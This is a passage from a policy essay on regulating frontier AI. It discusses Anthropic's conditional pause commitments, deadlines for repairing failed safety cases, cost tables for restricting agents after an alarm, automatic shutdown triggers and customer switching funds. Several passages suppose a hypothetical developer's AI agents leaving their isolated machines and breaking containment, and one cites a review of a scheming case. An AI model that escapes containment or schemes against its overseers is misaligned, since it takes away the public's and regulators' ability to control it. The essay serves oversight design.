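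Anthropic has retained some conditional commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits it to delaying development and deployment in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and it would delay until its own precautions were at least as good.

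A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic itself decides whether either condition is met. The promises don't cover a situation that may be the most likely one, in which several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit to it.

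It has since used that freedom. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on legislation that also announced the six-week training delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They had been trading for only 11 days, so the rise is weak evidence against the assumption that investors always punish caution.

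Amodei no longer asks people to rely on such decisions. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he wants regulators to be able to block commercial releases as well as internal training and deployment if they consider the risk unacceptable. That power would cover Tarn's agents, which the company uses only in its own offices. It also appears to go further than Anthropic's draft bill.

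### Repairs that outlast the model

Corvin, the insurer, might have taken a year to correct its model and find the missing capital, and it would still have been insuring the same river valleys at the end. AI developers replace their products much faster than that. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models could help people with dangerous biology, but says more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Mathur reports that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

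If Tarn releases a new model every four months and has six months to repair its safety case, at least one new model will arrive before the repair is due. Tarn could argue that the new model has its own safety case, so the old failure no longer matters. The regulator should therefore tie the restriction to the failed claim rather than to the model. If the claim about containment is false, every later system that depends on it should come under the same restriction until Tarn replaces the claim.

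What Tarn may run during the repair matters more than a shorter deadline. The regulator can demand a repair plan within days, but a review that needs three months won't be trustworthy if it is done in three weeks. A slow repair mainly costs Tarn money if the agents stay on isolated machines, but the public bears the risk of every delay if the agents keep their network access.

A waiting period would also give the regulator more time, without requiring it to find a fault first. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei suggests that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself. Ninety days would be long enough for a review like the one of DeepMind's scheming case, but 14 days would probably be enough only to find an obvious problem.

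### Between the finding and the decision

On the first night, the regulator knows that something has gone wrong but not whether the safety case has failed in a way that matters. As with switching the agents off, a temporary restriction is worthwhile if the expected harm without it exceeds its cost. Suppose the restriction would cost $2 million a day, and the agents would do an average of $20 million of harm a day if the case has failed. The regulator should then impose the restriction whenever it thinks the chance that the case has failed is above 10 per cent.

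The best arrangement also depends on how quickly investigators can recognise a false alarm. Suppose the regulator receives ten alarms, of which two are real. A quick check takes 10 days and a full review takes 90. A false alarm ends when the investigators recognise it, and a real failure keeps the agents restricted until day 90. With the same invented costs, the totals in millions of dollars are:

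| Arrangement | Cost of restrictions | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict at once and wait for the full review | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Restrict at once and release the safe agents after the quick check | 520 | 0 | 520 |
| Do the quick check first, then restrict | 320 | 400 | 720 |
| Do the full review first | 0 | 3,600 | 3,600 |

An immediate restriction with a quick check is cheapest if the check is reliable. If it wrongly clears one of the two real failures, that system runs for another 80 days and causes $1.6 billion of harm. The total cost then rises to $1.96 billion, which is more than the cost of keeping all ten systems restricted for the full 90 days. The regulator should therefore release a system early only if the check gives positive evidence of a false alarm, such as logs proving that the agent never left its machine, and not just because the check found no problem in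 10 days.

These figures also treat harm as a steady daily amount. If one of the failures could cause an irreversible disaster, even a very reliable quick check may not justify an early release.

The first restriction could take effect automatically or be left to an official. Automatic triggers work best for events that people can recognise without much argument, such as an agent leaving its closed environment, a safety case passing its expiry date, or a developer missing a deadline in its repair plan. They work badly for capability thresholds. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons once, and it says the research threshold has been difficult to define in practice. If crossing such a threshold triggered a shutdown automatically, the developer and the regulator would spend the first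 week arguing about what the threshold meant.

An automatic trigger would also give tests consequences. thezvi supports mandatory testing and outside audits but doubts that they would have any real consequences for developers. If a missing test triggered the restriction, Tarn couldn't gain by postponing a test it might fail.

An official with discretion can ignore a trivial alarm or respond to a danger nobody foresaw, but can also use it to punish an enemy. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, in comments reproduced by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, says that a power like the FRONTIER Act's emergency shutdown power would be among the easiest to abuse for a president who disliked an AI company. A published list of automatic triggers leaves less room for such abuse, because the official doesn't choose which company to restrict.

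It would be reasonable for the listed restrictions to start automatically and to end only by a decision with published reasons. For a danger not on the list, an official could impose a restriction for a few days and would then need a judge's approval to extend it.

Legislators also have to decide what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If the restriction lapses, Tarn gains by sending the regulator more documents than it can review in time. If the restriction continues, an understaffed regulator could keep safe agents switched off for months. For systems that could cause irreversible harm, the restriction should continue, but Tarn should be able to ask a judge to order a decision by a fixed date.

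### Who pays when customers have to switch

The regulator will find it harder to act against Tarn's product than against its agents, because thousands of other organisations may depend on the product. If 2,000 customers each had to spend $100,000 to move to another model, the switch would cost them $200 million in total, though none of them caused the failure.

If they have to pay, they will join Tarn in lobbying against the fallback. Tarn would also have a reason to make its product hard to leave, since a regulator will hesitate to restrict a model that hospitals and banks can't replace. A developer could therefore make the fallback less credible just by selling a lot of its product.

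Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. On that principle, Tarn should compensate its customers if it broke a promise to monitor its systems. But if the failure came from an unknown flaw in software that Tarn had chosen carefully, the customers might receive nothing.

Making Tarn pay in every case would protect its customers better, but the extra $200 million would add to Tarn's losses from reporting a defect. The regulator could avoid this by collecting the money in advance. Tarn would pay a non-refundable fee into a switching fund for each customer it signed up, and the fund would cover the cost of moving if the regulator restricted the product. Since Tarn would already have paid, hiding a defect would not save it any of that money.

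Money won't help a hospital that has no other system ready. Organisations that provide essential services should keep an alternative, even a slower or less capable one, and practise switching to it. The regulator should check this before Tarn sells to them, because afterwards it may be unable to apply the fallback without harming patients.
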